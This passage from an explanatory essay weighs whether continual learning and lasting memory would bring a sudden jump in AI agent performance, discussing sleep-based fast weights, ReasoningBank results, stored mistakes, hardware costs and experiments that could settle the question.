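They report that sleep helps most when a problem needs deeper reasoning. Sleep did help more on six-operation problems than on easy ones, which the models often solved without it, but in both models the gain was smaller at eight operations than at six. With a window of only 512 tokens, sleep also raised Ouro's accuracy on two-operation problems from 59.6% to 90.5%, so it helped with plain storage and retrieval too.

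The training and test problems both had between one and eight operations, so these results do not show that the model can solve new kinds of problem. The fast weights also start from zero with each new input, so the experiment tests memory within one task, although it suggests that lasting memory may also need computation when the model stores information. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) adds that Lee and colleagues designed their data for this purpose, which leaves open whether sleep helps a model trained on ordinary web text adapt to new material.

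*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) is closer to continual learning than Lee and colleagues' paper, because its method moves new information into lasting weights. In one test, a model learns to translate new languages one after another, which shows whether learning a later language makes it worse at translating earlier ones. This is still much narrower than learning a job. On several tests with long inputs, the method did better than leaving the material in the prompt.

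### The argument for a jump

The best-known case for the importance of continual learning is a 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When he writes with a language model, its suggestions improve as it sees how he rewrites its paragraphs, but the model loses this understanding when the session ends. He doubts that summaries can replace what is lost. A coding agent may undo a hard-won improvement because its summary left out the reason for the change, and nobody could learn the saxophone just by reading notes from earlier students.

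As a forecast, the argument has three steps:

1. Models already reason well enough for most work.
2. They fail at long work mainly because they don't accumulate experience.
3. Solving this problem would therefore bring a jump, because it would release ability that the models already have.

Some people go further and predict that, above a certain level of ability, a weaker model with good lasting memory will outperform a stronger one without it. Companies that build memory systems make similar claims. In its June 2026 article, Microsoft called the lack of a principled memory system "the critical bottleneck" for assistants that work on a project for months. Microsoft was presenting its own solution, and its tests measured recall of conversations rather than performance on months-long projects.

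The first premise holds for many short tasks, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games. But OpenAI's agents couldn't complete most of the company's longer research tasks on their own, and models did poorly when METR asked them to design evaluations. A capable new employee might also fail at such work for lack of experience, so these results don't show whether the models lacked experience or something else. One test is to give a model everything an experienced colleague would consult, in an input short enough for it to use reliably. If it still fails, lasting memory alone won't fix the problem.

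The second premise draws on a real difference between people and models. Someone who fails at a step can practise it until it becomes routine, even if that takes weeks. A model with fixed weights can use only what is in its context window or what its harness fetches. At the rate Zhu and colleagues measured for an ordinary web research agent, even a million-token window would fill up after about 600 rounds.

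On the other hand, METR's time horizons grew from minutes to about 12 hours even though each model's weights stayed fixed after release, so that growth can't have required continual learning. But METR's tasks are self-contained, so they give little advantage to someone who has spent a year on the same project. The premise is more convincing for jobs that depend on such experience than for long tasks in general. Models also fail at long tasks for other reasons, such as bad plans and small errors that compound.

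The third premise goes furthest beyond the evidence. ReasoningBank improved scores by between 3 and 9 points, and by less in unfamiliar domains. These gains are useful but not a jump. However, Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept their system simple, and small early gains don't rule out a large one later. If an agent has both poor notes and poor retrieval, fixing only one may barely change its score.

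A jump would also be more likely if each lesson built on the last. Suppose every completed task removes 1% of an agent's remaining errors. After 100 tasks, the agent makes 37% as many errors as at the start. After 500, it makes less than 1% as many and, if errors are rare and independent, can complete tasks about 150 times as long. But if experience can prevent only half of the errors, because the rest come from weak reasoning, the error rate never falls below half its original value and the length of task at most doubles. The argument for a jump depends on the share of errors that experience can prevent, which nobody has measured for long jobs.

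Sharing memory between copies of an agent could speed this up. If one copy's lessons were useful to the others, a thousand copies that each complete one task a day could gather a thousand tasks' worth of experience daily. Microsoft has a project on sharing memory between agents and teams, but access to that memory has to be limited, since a company may not want its competitors' agents to learn from its work.

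### Can notes become skill?

Suppose someone invents a board game, explains the rules to a model and plays against it. The model can write down its mistakes, and a fresh copy that reads these notes will probably play better. The notes should improve as models get better at explaining their mistakes. But reading every book on chess doesn't make someone a grandmaster, who recognises good moves without looking anything up. A language model would probably also need to train on many games to reach that level, which would mean changing its weights.

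External memory can also hold programs, not just advice. Claude Opus 5 wrote scripts for ARC-AGI-3, and a model could similarly write a chess program, save it and use it in every later game. It could then play well without any change to its weights. This works for skills that someone can express as code, but it is much less promising for judging whether a paragraph suits a particular reader, the kind of skill in Patel's example.

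Even when words can describe a skill, it is hard to write notes that are both detailed and widely applicable. In a small trial by Ho and colleagues, the most detailed notes helped a model solve four of ten puzzles, and more general versions mostly did worse. But detailed notes are harder to match to a new puzzle. A person who has practised a skill doesn't face this choice in the same way, because they can adapt the skill to a new situation without first finding the right note.

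### Stored mistakes

A wrong lesson can mislead an agent in every later task where the agent recalls it. Ho and colleagues therefore assume that there is some way to check a solution, such as test cases, before the system learns from it. Many jobs have no such check. For example, a lease summary can look fine for years before anyone notices that it left out a clause.

ReasoningBank's results are more encouraging. Its judge was right about whether an attempt had succeeded only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, yet lessons still raised Flash's score on those tasks from 39.0% to 49.7%. In simulations, success rates were similar whether the judge was right 70% or 90% of the time, and highest when it was always right. Lessons from failures contributed to the gain, since a bank built only from successes reached 46.5%. But adding failures to another memory method, which stores routines from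 past work, lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%.

These tests covered at most a few hundred tasks and used a bank that never deleted anything. Over years of use, outdated lessons could become a bigger problem than wrong ones. A company can search its notes for a bad lesson and remove it. But if training has put the lesson into the weights, the company may have to return to an older version and lose everything the model has learned since.

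### Would the gains arrive all at once?

Companies have good reason to release partial solutions as soon as they are useful. Coding agents already save notes to disk, and memory systems such as Memora can be added to existing models. Each improvement raises performance a little, so performance trends will already include part of the benefit of lasting memory before anyone solves continual learning. Gradual improvement can still make particular jobs possible quite suddenly, for example when an agent becomes reliable enough for a company to stop checking its work.

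Hardware also limits how quickly learning through weights could spread. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it, so an agent that trained once on everything it read would need about four times as much compute as one that only read it. Similarly, the four passes in Lee and colleagues' method cut training speed to roughly a quarter.

Separate weights for each customer would take up memory as well. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, so giving a thousand customers their own versions would take a thousand terabytes instead of one. Developers can reduce this by storing only a small set of changes for each customer, though a small set may hold less of what the model has learned. Notes avoid most of these problems, but long contexts, another substitute for lasting memory, need the same scarce memory chips. These problems would probably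 slow the spread of continual learning rather than prevent it.

### What to look for

The two sides expect different results from the same experiments.

| Observation | Favours a jump | Favours gradual gains |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does thousands of related tasks, with and without memory | The gap keeps widening | The gap levels off early |
| An agent uses lessons from one field in another | It completes many more whole tasks | Only familiar kinds of task improve |
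| A weaker model with memory competes with a stronger one without | The weaker model overtakes it and stays ahead | The stronger model stays ahead, or the next release restores its lead |
| A model gets an expert's full notes in a short input | It can then do most of the expert's work | It still fails for other reasons |
| A company releases a model that learns from use | Success in long jobs rises far above the trend | Success stays close to the trend |

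ReasoningBank has produced early results on some of these questions. Its small gains in unfamiliar domains favour the gradual view. The comparison between the two Gemini models favours the case for memory on website tasks but not on software tasks. The first experiment in the table would be the most informative, if run for long enough to show whether further lessons keep improving performance.

Forecasters could miss such a jump if they rely on ordinary benchmarks. Most start every task with an empty memory, so a model that improves greatly over six months in an office could get the same score as on its first day. To detect that improvement, a benchmark would have to give the same agent a long series of related tasks and measure how its success rate changes over the series.
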